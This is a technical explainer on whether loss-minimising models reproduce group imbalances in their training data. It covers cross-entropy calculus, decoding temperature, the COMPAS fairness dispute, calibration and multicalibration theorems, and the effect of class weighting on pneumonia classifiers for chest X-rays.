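# Do loss-minimising models reproduce the group imbalances in their training data?

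## Why minimising cross-entropy means matching frequencies

A classifier learns from labelled images or records, and a language model learns by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. In both cases, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, a score that measures how badly the predictions fit the examples. For most classifiers and nearly all language models, that loss is cross-entropy.

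Training data are rarely balanced across groups of people. English text about nurses mostly concerns women, and a medical label may occur more often with one ethnic group than with another. A model fitted to such data may show the same imbalance in its outputs (reproduction), a larger one (amplification) or a smaller one (dampening). A short calculus argument shows that an ideal model trained to minimise cross-entropy reproduces the imbalance. Real systems often depart from this result, and the argument's assumptions help explain why.

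### Two kinds of imbalance

A dataset has group-label imbalance when a label, job or outcome occurs more often with one group than with another. It has group-size imbalance when far fewer of its examples come from one group than from another. A dataset can have either imbalance without the other, though people confuse the two.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to test hair-colour classifiers, has a strong group-label imbalance. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), 44% of the pictures show non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. Men are well represented, at 42% of the pictures, but only about 2% of them are blond, compared with about 24% of the women. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) draws the same distinction between group-label imbalance and rarity, using pets. If 88% of the cat pictures in a training set show indoor scenes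 and 88% of the dog pictures show outdoor ones, the setting is correlated with the label. A subpopulation that is only rare has no such correlation, but models can still do badly on it.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into three factors: the evidence from features that define the label, how strongly an attribute such as sex is associated with the label, and how common the label is overall. The paper also sorts twelve datasets by the kinds of skew each contains. CelebA has an association between attribute and label, but neither sex is under-represented. MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with 303,591 training images, has under-represented groups but no such association.

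Group-label imbalance is a difference in frequencies, so it changes the best possible prediction. Group-size imbalance doesn't change the best prediction for either group, but it makes the smaller group's harder to estimate. An estimate of a true frequency of 90% is typically off by about one percentage point with 1,000 examples and by about seven with 20. Group size also matters when a model is too simple to fit both groups at once. Every example counts equally in the average loss, so the larger group has more influence on the fit.

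### What the outputs are compared with

Whether a model reproduces an imbalance depends on the reference distribution, the frequencies used to judge its outputs. These frequencies could come from the training data, the world, or a chosen ideal such as equal shares.

The calculations below use an invented example in which the pronoun is "she" in 90% of the training sentences about a nurse and "he" in the other 10% (real text also has "they", which the example leaves out). According to *Employed people by detailed occupation*, a table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 87.3% of the country's 3.5 million registered nurses in 2025. The ideal share might be 50%. A model that gives "she” a probability of 0.9 therefore matches its training data exactly, but is 2.7 percentage points above women's actual share of US registered nurses and 40 points above an equal share.

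The text matches the workforce closely in this example only because the 90% is made up. In real text the two can differ. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, counted how often writers on Reddit and Wikipedia put a word like "male" or "female" in front of 37 occupation nouns. They found very weak evidence that writers mention gender mainly when it is surprising for the job, the way people tend to mention a banana's colour when it is blue but not when it is yellow. The correlation between gender mentions and how lopsided a job is was 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. Mentions of either gender rose instead with the share of women in the job, with a correlation of 0.49 on Reddit. The study counted adjectives but not pronouns, so it gives no figure for "she" after "nurse". It does show that writers have their own habits of marking gender, which one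 would not predict from a headcount of workers.

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) compared the occupations that models linked to each pronoun with people's beliefs about which jobs are male or female, and with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The models' choices matched the beliefs more closely. This is what one would expect if text records stereotypes as well as facts, but the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the text from that of any later training.

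The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on a model. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, tested ten models that fill in a blanked-out word. They scored each model once against near-equal shares (45% to 55% for either gender) and once against national statistics. With American occupations, the large version of the model RoBERTa agreed with near-equal shares in 0.31% of cases and with the statistics in 42.81%. The second figure overstates how well the model matches the statistics, because all of the agreement came from female-dominated jobs and none from male-dominated ones. A model would get the same score by favouring female words for nearly every job.

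Cross-entropy compares a model's predictions only with the training data, not with the actual workforce or an ideal. Whether matching the data's frequencies is desirable is a separate question.

### The calculation

Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually occurred. Call the model's probability for "she" q. On a sentence that continues with "she" the loss is −ln q, and on one that continues with "he" it is −ln(1 − q). Averaged over the training sentences this comes to

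L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

The table gives the average loss for four choices of q. Excess loss is the average loss minus that of the best possible predictor. The last column shows squared error, an alternative loss, for comparison.

| Probability given to "she" | Average cross-entropy | Excess loss (cross-entropy) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.37 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.090 |
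| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.100 |

Raising the predicted probability of "she" from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 in nine sentences out of ten, but raises it from 2.3 to 4.6 in the tenth, so the average loss rises. If the predicted probability is exactly 1, a single "he" in the data makes the average loss infinite.

The derivative of L is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q). Setting it to zero gives 0.9(1 − q) = 0.1q, so q = 0.9. The second derivative is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. With a general frequency p in place of 0.9, the derivative is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so a training step that follows the slope downhill moves q towards the data's frequency from either side. The algebra is the same for any subject matter, so if 90% of the sentences had "he",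 it would lead to 0.9 for "he".

Xie (2024) gives the proof for any number of labels in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*. The expected cross-entropy equals a quantity fixed by the data plus a measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce only the distance, which reaches zero when the probabilities match.

Cross-entropy shares this property with a family of losses. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones, and strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a way to score weather forecasters that would not reward dishonest forecasts. He chose squared error, which also has its minimum at 0.9 in the table.

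Many reasonable-looking losses are not proper. One example is the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability q of "she" and the outcome (1 for "she", 0 for "he"). If 90% of the outcomes are "she", the average error is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q. This is lowest at q = 1, so a model that minimised it would turn a 90% skew into certainty. The choice of loss alone can therefore cause amplification.

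Proper losses have the same best prediction but can rank wrong predictions differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. If "she" is correct 90% of the time, predicting it with probability 0.9999 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.92, worse than the 0.693 from an even split. The same prediction has an average squared error of about 0.1, much better than the even split's 0.25. The rankings differ because cross-entropy penalises near-certain predictions unusually heavily when they are wrong.

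### Hedging and calibration

The loss is still 0.325 at the optimum because the sentence does not determine which pronoun comes next. A model that gives an intermediate probability for this reason is hedging. Hedging has a lower average loss over many sentences than certainty does, even though a certain prediction that happens to be right has a lower loss on a single sentence. Hedging too much also raises the loss, and an even split has an excess loss of 0.37, more than twice that of an overconfident 0.99 for "she". If a model gives "she" and "he" equal probability after training on this text, the cause is something other than plain cross-entropy on the original sentences. For example, reweighting the average so that each "he" sentence counts nine times would move the minimum to 0.5.

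A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out positive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 40% of the days with a forecast of 40% rain. In the nurse example, "she" should follow in 90% of the places where the model gives it probability 0.9. Group calibration is a stricter requirement that the model be calibrated within each group separately.

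A calibrated model may still predict poorly. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about predictors that always output the average. This applies to stereotypes because "90% of nurses are she" is such an average.

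### Overall and conditional frequencies

So far the model's only information about the pronoun has been the word "nurse". Now suppose the text is "The nurse paused while he adjusted his tie, and then" and the next word is a pronoun. The right probability for "she" is now close to zero, whatever the share of women among nurses in the rest of the data. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem. When a forecaster sees some input before each forecast, a proper loss is lowest if the forecast for every input equals the distribution of outcomes given that input. The model's target is therefore the conditional frequency, and the overall 90% applies only to sentences with no other information about the pronoun.

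Ignoring context raises a model's loss. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 nurse sentences use "she" and 100 use "he". Suppose also that 400 of the 1,000, with the same nine-to-one ratio, contain an earlier pronoun that determines the answer. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in every sentence has an average loss of 0.325. A model that uses the earlier pronoun has almost no loss on those 400 sentences and 0.325 on the other 600, for an average of 0.195. Both models are calibrated, but only the second has learned how the pronoun depends on context.

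Most clues are weaker than a pronoun. Suppose the text mentions a tie but not its owner, and that ties appear in 20% of the sentences about male nurses and 1% of those about female nurses. Before the tie, the odds are nine to one for "she". The tie is twenty times more likely with a man, so the odds become nine to twenty, and the right probability for "she" is 0.31. The general skew still affects the answer, because with equal numbers of men and women the probability would have been below 0.05.

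A model's use of context shows whether it has matched its data. It should rely on the general skew when the context gives no clues, combine the skew with weak clues, and drop it when the context is decisive. A model that still prefers "she" after "he adjusted his tie" has not matched its data. Its loss is higher than it needs to be, and more or better training on the same text should correct the error.

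### From a probability to an output

Readers of generated text see only the chosen word, not its probability of 0.9. The rule that chooses the word, called decoding, can change the imbalance even when the model's probabilities match the training frequencies exactly.

Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability. Over 1,000 generated nurse sentences, it produces about 900 with "she" and 100 with "he", as in the data. Always choosing the most likely word produces 1,000 with "she", even though the model gives "he" a probability of 10%, matching the data. This method is better if the aim is to guess the actual next word, because always choosing "she" is right 90% of the time, while sampling is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Classifiers usually do the same, returning the label with the highest probability and discarding the probability itself.

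A temperature between 0 and 1 gives results between sampling from the model's own probabilities and always taking the likeliest word. The network computes a raw score for each possible word, divides it by the temperature, takes the exponential, and then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values widen the gaps between scores, which favours words that were already likely, and higher values narrow them. For two words, this raises the odds to the power of one over the temperature. If the odds of "she" are nine to one at temperature 1, they become about 23 to one at temperature 0.7, so "she" appears about 96% of the time. At temperature 2 they become three to one, or 75%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to taking the likeliest word.

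People who run language models have practical reasons not to sample freely at temperature 1. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe how errors build up in long generations, making the text more random with each step and lowering its quality. The usual remedy is truncation, which discards unlikely words before sampling but reduces diversity. In the nurse example, a rule that keeps only the most likely words until they cover 90% of the probability would keep only "she". This removes every male nurse from sentences of this kind, even though the rule doesn't take gender into account.

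The same probabilities can therefore produce "she" 75%, 90%, 96% or 100% of the time, depending on the decoding rule. A measurement of bias in generated text means little unless that rule is reported with it.

### What the result depends on

Minimising cross-entropy reproduces the data's frequencies only if there is enough data, the model is flexible enough, optimisation succeeds, and people read the outputs as probabilities. In each of the following cases, at least one of these conditions may not fully hold.

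Xie's experiments show that the data requirement can go unmet even in a toy problem. He trained small networks to tell which of two bell curves a number came from, a task where the true probability is known exactly. In the easiest version, the network matched that probability almost perfectly after 100 training updates. A version with a more complicated probability curve took 1,000 updates. When he moved one bell curve so that an important part of the range contained very few examples, the network was still clearly wrong there after 10,000 updates. A model can be wrong in the same way about a group that supplies few examples.

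Scarce data also makes a model's loss lower on its training examples than on new ones. Błasiok and colleagues use this gap to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks were large enough to fit small training sets completely, so reducing the training loss no longer improved the loss on new images. Newer models learn from so much data that the two losses are nearly equal.

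Kalai and colleagues give an example of why flexibility matters. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it must predict the next word from "out of" alone. If the two openings are equally common, it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. If the same model is trained on text where nine in ten such sentences begin with "She", its best available prediction is "her" with probability 0.9, even when the sentence begins with "He". The overall skew affects the prediction even though the opening already determines the pronoun, because the model is too limited to use that context.

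No one expects optimisation to find the best possible network, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that calibration does not require it. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its output probabilities alone would lower a strictly proper loss. Suppose a model gives 0.99 in cases where the frequency is 0.9. Replacing every 0.99 with 0.9 would cut the loss in those cases by 0.14, and a large network could easily learn this correction. If training has gone on until no gains that simple remain, the model should be close to calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to base models, language models trained only to predict text, and find them well calibrated on the meaning of short answers as well as on single tokens. They acknowledge that part of the argument is still an assumption about how training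 behaves. The argument also applies only to calibration, and a well-calibrated model may still miss the conditional frequencies, as the model that gives 0.9 to every nurse sentence does.

The last condition fails whenever a threshold, a low temperature or a truncation rule is applied to the probabilities before the user sees the output. It can also fail earlier, if the model is trained further on a different objective. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and worse calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues find the same pattern across several families of models. After such training, the calculus above no longer ties a probability of 0.9 for "she" to the share of "she" in any body of text.

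## Recidivism and income scores that are accurate for each group but unequal in their errors

A risk score estimates the probability of a single yes-or-no outcome, such as a new arrest or an income above $50,000, so it is the easiest kind of output to compare with the frequencies in the data. The base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in a group, often differs between groups. A score that fits such data well is accurate for each group on average, but once someone applies a cut-off to it, the group with the higher base rate usually has a higher rate of false alarms. The best-known public argument about this concerned a tool used in American courts.

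### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records and counted who had a new arrest within two years. It treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores of 5 or above as higher risk. The rates below are calculated from its counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

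| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate (rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (rated low risk, among those with a new arrest) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrests among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |
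| New arrests among those rated low risk | 35.0% | 28.8% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the unequal error rates resulted from calibrating the scores by race. The fifth row of the table shows that a higher-risk rating did mean roughly the same thing for both groups. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the claim of bias and argued that calibration was the right test.

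Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the overall two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the base rates and the last two rows of the table, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the subject of the complaint.

The imbalance grew at the cut-off between low and higher risk. Base rates differed by 12 percentage points, but the shares rated higher risk differed by 24. Among everyone in the data, 31% of people rated low risk and 61% of those rated higher risk had a new arrest. Replacing each rating with its probability gives an average predicted risk of 49% for black defendants and 42% for white defendants, a gap of only 7 points. The two ratings therefore reduce the imbalance in new arrests when read as probabilities, but double it when read as flags.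 The cut-off amplifies the imbalance in the same way as always choosing the most likely word does in a language model.

### Sufficiency, separation and independence

Both sides of the dispute asked for equal treatment but defined it differently. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) sets out the three usual definitions.

A score satisfies sufficiency if, among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. Knowing a person's group then adds no information about the outcome beyond the score. Group calibration is slightly stricter, because the shared frequency must also equal the score. A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated in this sense. The claim that COMPAS was "calibrated by race" was therefore a claim about sufficiency.

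Separation requires scores to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no rating, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which is what ProPublica tested. Independence ignores the outcome and requires the same distribution of scores in every group, so the average predicted risk must be equal even where base rates differ.

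A score can be sufficient for one grouping of people but not for another. COMPAS was close to sufficient for race, but not for sex. Among defendants in its top risk category, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why equal accuracy gives unequal errors

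An invented example shows the conflict. Groups A and B each have 600 people, with base rates of 50% and 30% respectively. Everyone gets a score of either 0.2 or 0.8, and both scores are calibrated in both groups, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 turn out positive in each group. The base rates then determine how many people get each score. In group A, 300 of the 600 people must score 0.8, while in group B only 100 of the 600 can.

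| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: positive / negative | 240 / 60 | 80 / 20 |
| Score 0.2: positive / negative | 60 / 240 | 100 / 400 |
| Share flagged at 0.8 | 50% | 16.7% |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 20/420 = 4.8% |
| False negative rate | 60/300 = 20% | 100/180 = 55.6% |

People with a negative outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although each score is correct on average in both groups. Most people with a positive outcome in group B are not flagged. The gap between the groups also grows from 20 points in the average score to 33 points in the share of people flagged.

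Flagging a random 16% of the people in group B with a score of 0.2 would equalise the false positive rates. It would add 64 false positives and 16 true positives. Wrong decisions in group B would rise from 120 to 168, and the share of its flagged people who are positive would fall from 80% to 53%. The false negative rates would still differ, at 20% and 47%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

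false positive rate = base-rate odds × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Base-rate odds are the number of positives divided by the number of negatives, and precision is the share of flagged people who are positive. If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, they cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates comes from base rates alone. If both races had the tool's overall precision (61%) and false negative rate (37%), their false positive rates would still be 42% and 26%, which accounts for about three quarters of the observed difference. A stricter cut-off doesn't remove the imbalance, which Chouldechova found to be substantial at a threshold of 7 as well as at 4.

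Unequal error rates matter when the rating decides a penalty. If everyone with a high rating gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum, the average sentences of black and white defendants who do not reoffend differ by the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. With the COMPAS false positive rates and sentences ten months apart, that is about two months.

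Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the corresponding result for the scores themselves, with no cut-off. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: the scores are calibrated within each group, people in the positive class have the same average score in both groups, and people in the negative class do too.

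The reason is that the scores in a calibrated group add up to the number of positives. If x is the average score of the positives and y that of the negatives, the positives' total shortfall from 1 must equal the negatives' total excess over 0, so base-rate odds × (1 − x) = y. Two groups with the same x and y but different odds can satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the example, x is 0.68 for group A and 0.47 for group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if the base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect.

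Some researchers conclude that risk scores should not have to satisfy separation. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) takes this view, pointing out that a score can violate separation even when it is perfectly calibrated in two groups and equally good at ranking people within each. COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well by race, putting pairs of defendants in the right order of risk 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants.

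### Low loss implies group calibration

When a score cannot meet every fairness criterion, ordinary training favours some over others. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising a proper loss leads towards sufficiency and group calibration, even without a fairness constraint.

Their benchmark is the predictor that gives each person the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same features and the same group. It is always calibrated in every group, and its excess loss is zero by definition. The calibration gap measures the distance between each person's score and the actual frequency among people in their group with that score, averaged over everyone. The theorem bounds one by the other:

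calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess loss / κ)

calibration gap for one group ≤ 2 √(excess loss / (group share × κ))

The same bounds hold for the sufficiency gap, which compares how often the outcome occurs in a group at a given score with how often it occurs among everyone at that score. The constant κ describes how steeply the loss rises as a prediction moves away from the true probability. If the true probability is p, predicting q must produce an excess loss of at least κ(p − q)². For squared error, the excess loss is exactly (p − q)², so κ is 1.

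The proof starts from this definition. The average squared distance between the model's scores and the benchmark's is at most the excess loss divided by κ. Among people in one group to whom the model gives 0.7, the frequency of the outcome equals the average of their benchmark scores, so the calibration error at 0.7 is the distance between 0.7 and that average. Averaging can cancel individual errors but cannot make them larger, so the calibration gap is no bigger than the typical distance between the two sets of scores, which is at most √(excess loss / κ).

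This argument and the proof in the paper's appendix both give a constant of 1 for the calibration gap. The looser 4 in the theorem comes from the sufficiency gap. For one group's sufficiency gap, the constant is 4 in the appendix but 2 in the theorem. The 2 is correct, because the difference between the group's frequency and the overall frequency is at most the difference between the group's frequency and the score plus the difference between the score and the overall frequency, and each of these contributes at most one square root.

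The value of κ for cross-entropy depends on the units of the loss. Liu and colleagues give 2/log 2, or about 2.9, which is correct for a loss in bits. With natural logarithms, κ is 2. The nurse example confirms this. Predicting 0.5 when the true frequency is 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.16 and an excess loss of 0.37 in natural units. This is above the minimum of 0.32 that a κ of 2 requires, but below the 0.46 that 2.9 would require. In bits, the excess loss is 0.53, which is above both minimums.

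Group-size imbalance makes the guarantee much weaker for small groups. Suppose the excess loss is 0.001 in natural units. For a group that makes up half the population, the single-group bound is 0.063, or about six percentage points. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is 0.45, which is about seven times looser (a factor of √50) and hardly restricts the score. A small average excess loss can include a large error in a small group, because an excess of 0.001 over the whole population could be an excess of 0.1 confined to 1% of people.

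The square root also means that calibration improves slowly, since cutting the excess loss to a quarter only halves the bound. Liu and colleagues show that no better rate is possible in general. In their example, the features are points on a circle, and a point's group depends on which side of a line it falls. With n training examples, the excess loss shrinks like 1/n, but the calibration gap shrinks only like 1/√n. In a similar example where the smallest group has share p, the gap for such a group shrinks like 1/√(pn), so it depends on the number of examples from that group. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) uses the same effective sample size and so allows larger errors for smaller groups.

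Separation moves the other way. Liu and colleagues define a separation gap, the average distance between the mean score for people with a given outcome in one group and the mean for everyone with that outcome. They prove that

separation gap ≥ noise × base-rate spread − 2 √(excess loss / κ)

Noise is the fraction of the outcome's variance that remains once the features and the group are known. Base-rate spread is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate. In the two-group example, the noise is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, if 0.2 and 0.8 are the best possible predictions. The spread is 0.1, so the bound for a perfectly trained model is 0.067, which exactly equals the actual gap. The bound for independence omits the noise factor, so it is 0.1. As training reduces the excess loss, the subtracted term goes to zero and a violation becomes certain, so more data cannot reconcile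 the two sides of the COMPAS dispute.

### Income and recidivism data

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. One of them, UCI Adult, has 14 demographic features for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, on 80% of the people. They divided the score range into ten equal intervals and compared the groups by the share of their members in each interval who were high earners.

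With all features included, the scores were calibrated by both gender and race. When the researchers left group membership out of the features, calibration became only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every score range. The other features evidently carried most of the information that group membership would have added. The scores were also close to calibrated for groups by age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender. However, overlapping confidence intervals are a lenient test, especially for the smallest groups, which have the widest intervals and for which the theorem also gives the least assurance.

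As a stronger test of whether the gaps move as the theorem predicts, the researchers varied the number of training examples and averaged the results over ten random draws. The sufficiency gap fell as the loss on new people fell, and for race it approached zero. The separation gap stayed well above zero and did not shrink with more data. Removing features, or penalising large weights more heavily, raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap.

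The second dataset contains 7,214 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County records, with seven features each. The researchers again trained their own logistic regression, so the results concern ordinary loss minimisation on the county's data, not COMPAS itself. The scores were largely calibrated by gender, race and age, except in intervals with too few people to tell. Over 20 random draws, the sufficiency gap for race fell as the training set grew, while the separation gap levelled off at about 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap started at about 0.03 and did not improve. These estimates are noisier than those for Adult because the dataset has about a sixth as many people.

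In both datasets, the model reproduced the imbalance in the outcome it was trained on. The outcome in the Broward data is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a calibrated score will also reproduce that difference.

### Models that cannot reach the best predictor

The theorem is useful only if the excess loss is small. For squared error, Liu and colleagues split the excess into three parts, due to limited data, a limited class of models, and information about the group that the features lack. The third part matters when the group cannot be inferred from the input, as may happen with chest X-rays.

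A model can be calibrated even if it is far from the best predictor, as long as no adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result. A model's smooth calibration error, a measure of miscalibration, is at most the square root of the largest reduction in squared error that any smooth adjustment of its outputs could achieve. If no such adjustment lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, even if the predictions are otherwise poor.

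This condition can fail for simple models. Logistic regression always passes its weighted sum through the same S-shaped curve and cannot change that curve to fit the data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which it is miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss, although the user guide for the software library scikit-learn describes it as well calibrated by default. The choice of loss therefore did not guarantee the good calibration in the Adult and Broward experiments, which depended on those datasets. A decision tree is less prone to this failure because it can assign a new probability to each of its final branches.

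A model can also be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose it gives 0.4 to everyone in two equally large groups whose true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.5. It is calibrated overall, and replacing 0.4 with any other single number would not lower its loss. Adjusting the prediction for each group would cut the mean squared error by 0.01. Minimising loss therefore ensures calibration within groups only if the model can also make adjustments that depend on the group.

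### Calibration for many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group of a large collection, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. Their method starts from an existing model and searches for a group in which some score doesn't match the actual rate of the outcome. It corrects the score for that group, then searches again. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process has to end. They prove that any collection of sufficiently large groups has a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

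If correcting any calibration violation would lower the loss, ordinary training might remove them all in a large enough network. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. If a network of n nodes is badly calibrated for some group that a smaller network of k nodes can identify, adding k + 2 nodes could correct this and lower the loss by a definite amount. So either the original network was not close to the lowest loss for its size, or the lowest achievable loss drops noticeably between n and n + k + 2 nodes. The lowest achievable average squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so only a limited number of such drops are possible. At all other sizes, a network close to the lowest loss for its size is multicalibrated for these groups. The result extends to cross-entropy.

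The guarantee is again weak for small groups. The theorem limits a group's share of the population multiplied by its average error. For a network with the lowest loss for its size, the limit is √α, but the theorem exempts up to (k + 2)/α network sizes. For groups that a 100-node network can identify (k = 100), keeping the average error within ten percentage points means exempting up to 40,800 sizes if the group is half the population, and up to 102 million if it is 1%. The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best network, and it does not cover the algorithms people use in practice. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also objects that the result depends on an optimisation nobody can carry out.

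Experiments support the theory best on tables of personal data like Adult and Broward. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, trained more than 1,000 models on five such datasets and applied multicalibration corrections more than 40,000 times. In a survey of medical spending, a small neural network had a calibration error of 0.086 in its worst group. The best correction reduced this to 0.076, a difference within the noise. Logistic regression started at 0.083 and did not improve. A support vector machine, which trains on a loss that is not proper, improved from 0.186 to 0.104. Even the good models were far from equally well calibrated across groups. The neural network's error in its worst group was more than three times its overall error of 0.024.

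Larger models on images and text improved more. Hansen and colleagues reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that classified images of tissue. For a small language model that rated comments as toxic, multicalibration lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043. A standard method that adjusts all scores along a single curve, regardless of group, lowered it more, to 0.032. In that case, much of the worst group's error seems to have been overconfidence or underconfidence that affected everyone.

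Evidence from commercial use points to the same limits. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method for very large datasets. According to *Beyond average*, an article from LSE, where one of the researchers works, the method lowered cross-entropy loss for about 88% of the models on a company's internal platform and improved calibration error for 86%. Ordinary training had therefore left most of those models with a higher loss than they could have reached.

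*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring how far an existing model is from multicalibration can require more computation than learning a multicalibrated model from the start. The paper also cites a recent proof that, for a finite collection of groups, the number of examples needed to learn a multicalibrated model grows as one over the cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

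## Chest X-rays and the effect of hedging and reweighting on calibration

The calibration guarantees for risk scores assume that training minimises a proper loss, but developers of medical classifiers often change the loss. Pneumonia appears in fewer than 2% of the images in one widely used collection of chest X-rays, and missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, so developers give each pneumonia image more weight in the loss. This practice, called class weighting, addresses a label that is rare overall, not group-label or group-size imbalance, but it changes the predicted probabilities in every group.

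### Pneumonia classifiers with three class weights

*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) measured the effect of reweighting on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with automatically generated labels for fourteen diseases. Neural networks were trained to detect only pneumonia. The loss on each pneumonia image was multiplied by a weight β, and the loss on every other image by 1 − β. A β of 0.5 weights the two kinds of image equally, while 0.9 makes a pneumonia image count nine times as much as any other and 0.99 makes it count 99 times as much. CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector, had used a weight of about 0.99 to offset the rarity of the disease.

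Two networks trained in the same way can differ by chance, so the researchers averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image, using only networks that had not trained on it. They then sorted the images by score into ten equal bins and compared the average score in each bin with the share of images labelled as pneumonia.

With β at 0.5, scores and pneumonia rates agreed in all ten bins. The scores were too high with β at 0.9 and much too high at 0.99. By the usual definition, the weighted networks were badly calibrated, but their errors closely followed a curve that one can calculate from β alone.

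### The minimum of a weighted loss

Suppose that a share p of the images that look a certain way show pneumonia, and that the model gives them all the probability q. The average weighted cross-entropy is

L(q) = −βp ln q − (1 − β)(1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives βp(1 − q) = (1 − β)(1 − p)q, and so

q = βp / (βp + (1 − β)(1 − p)).

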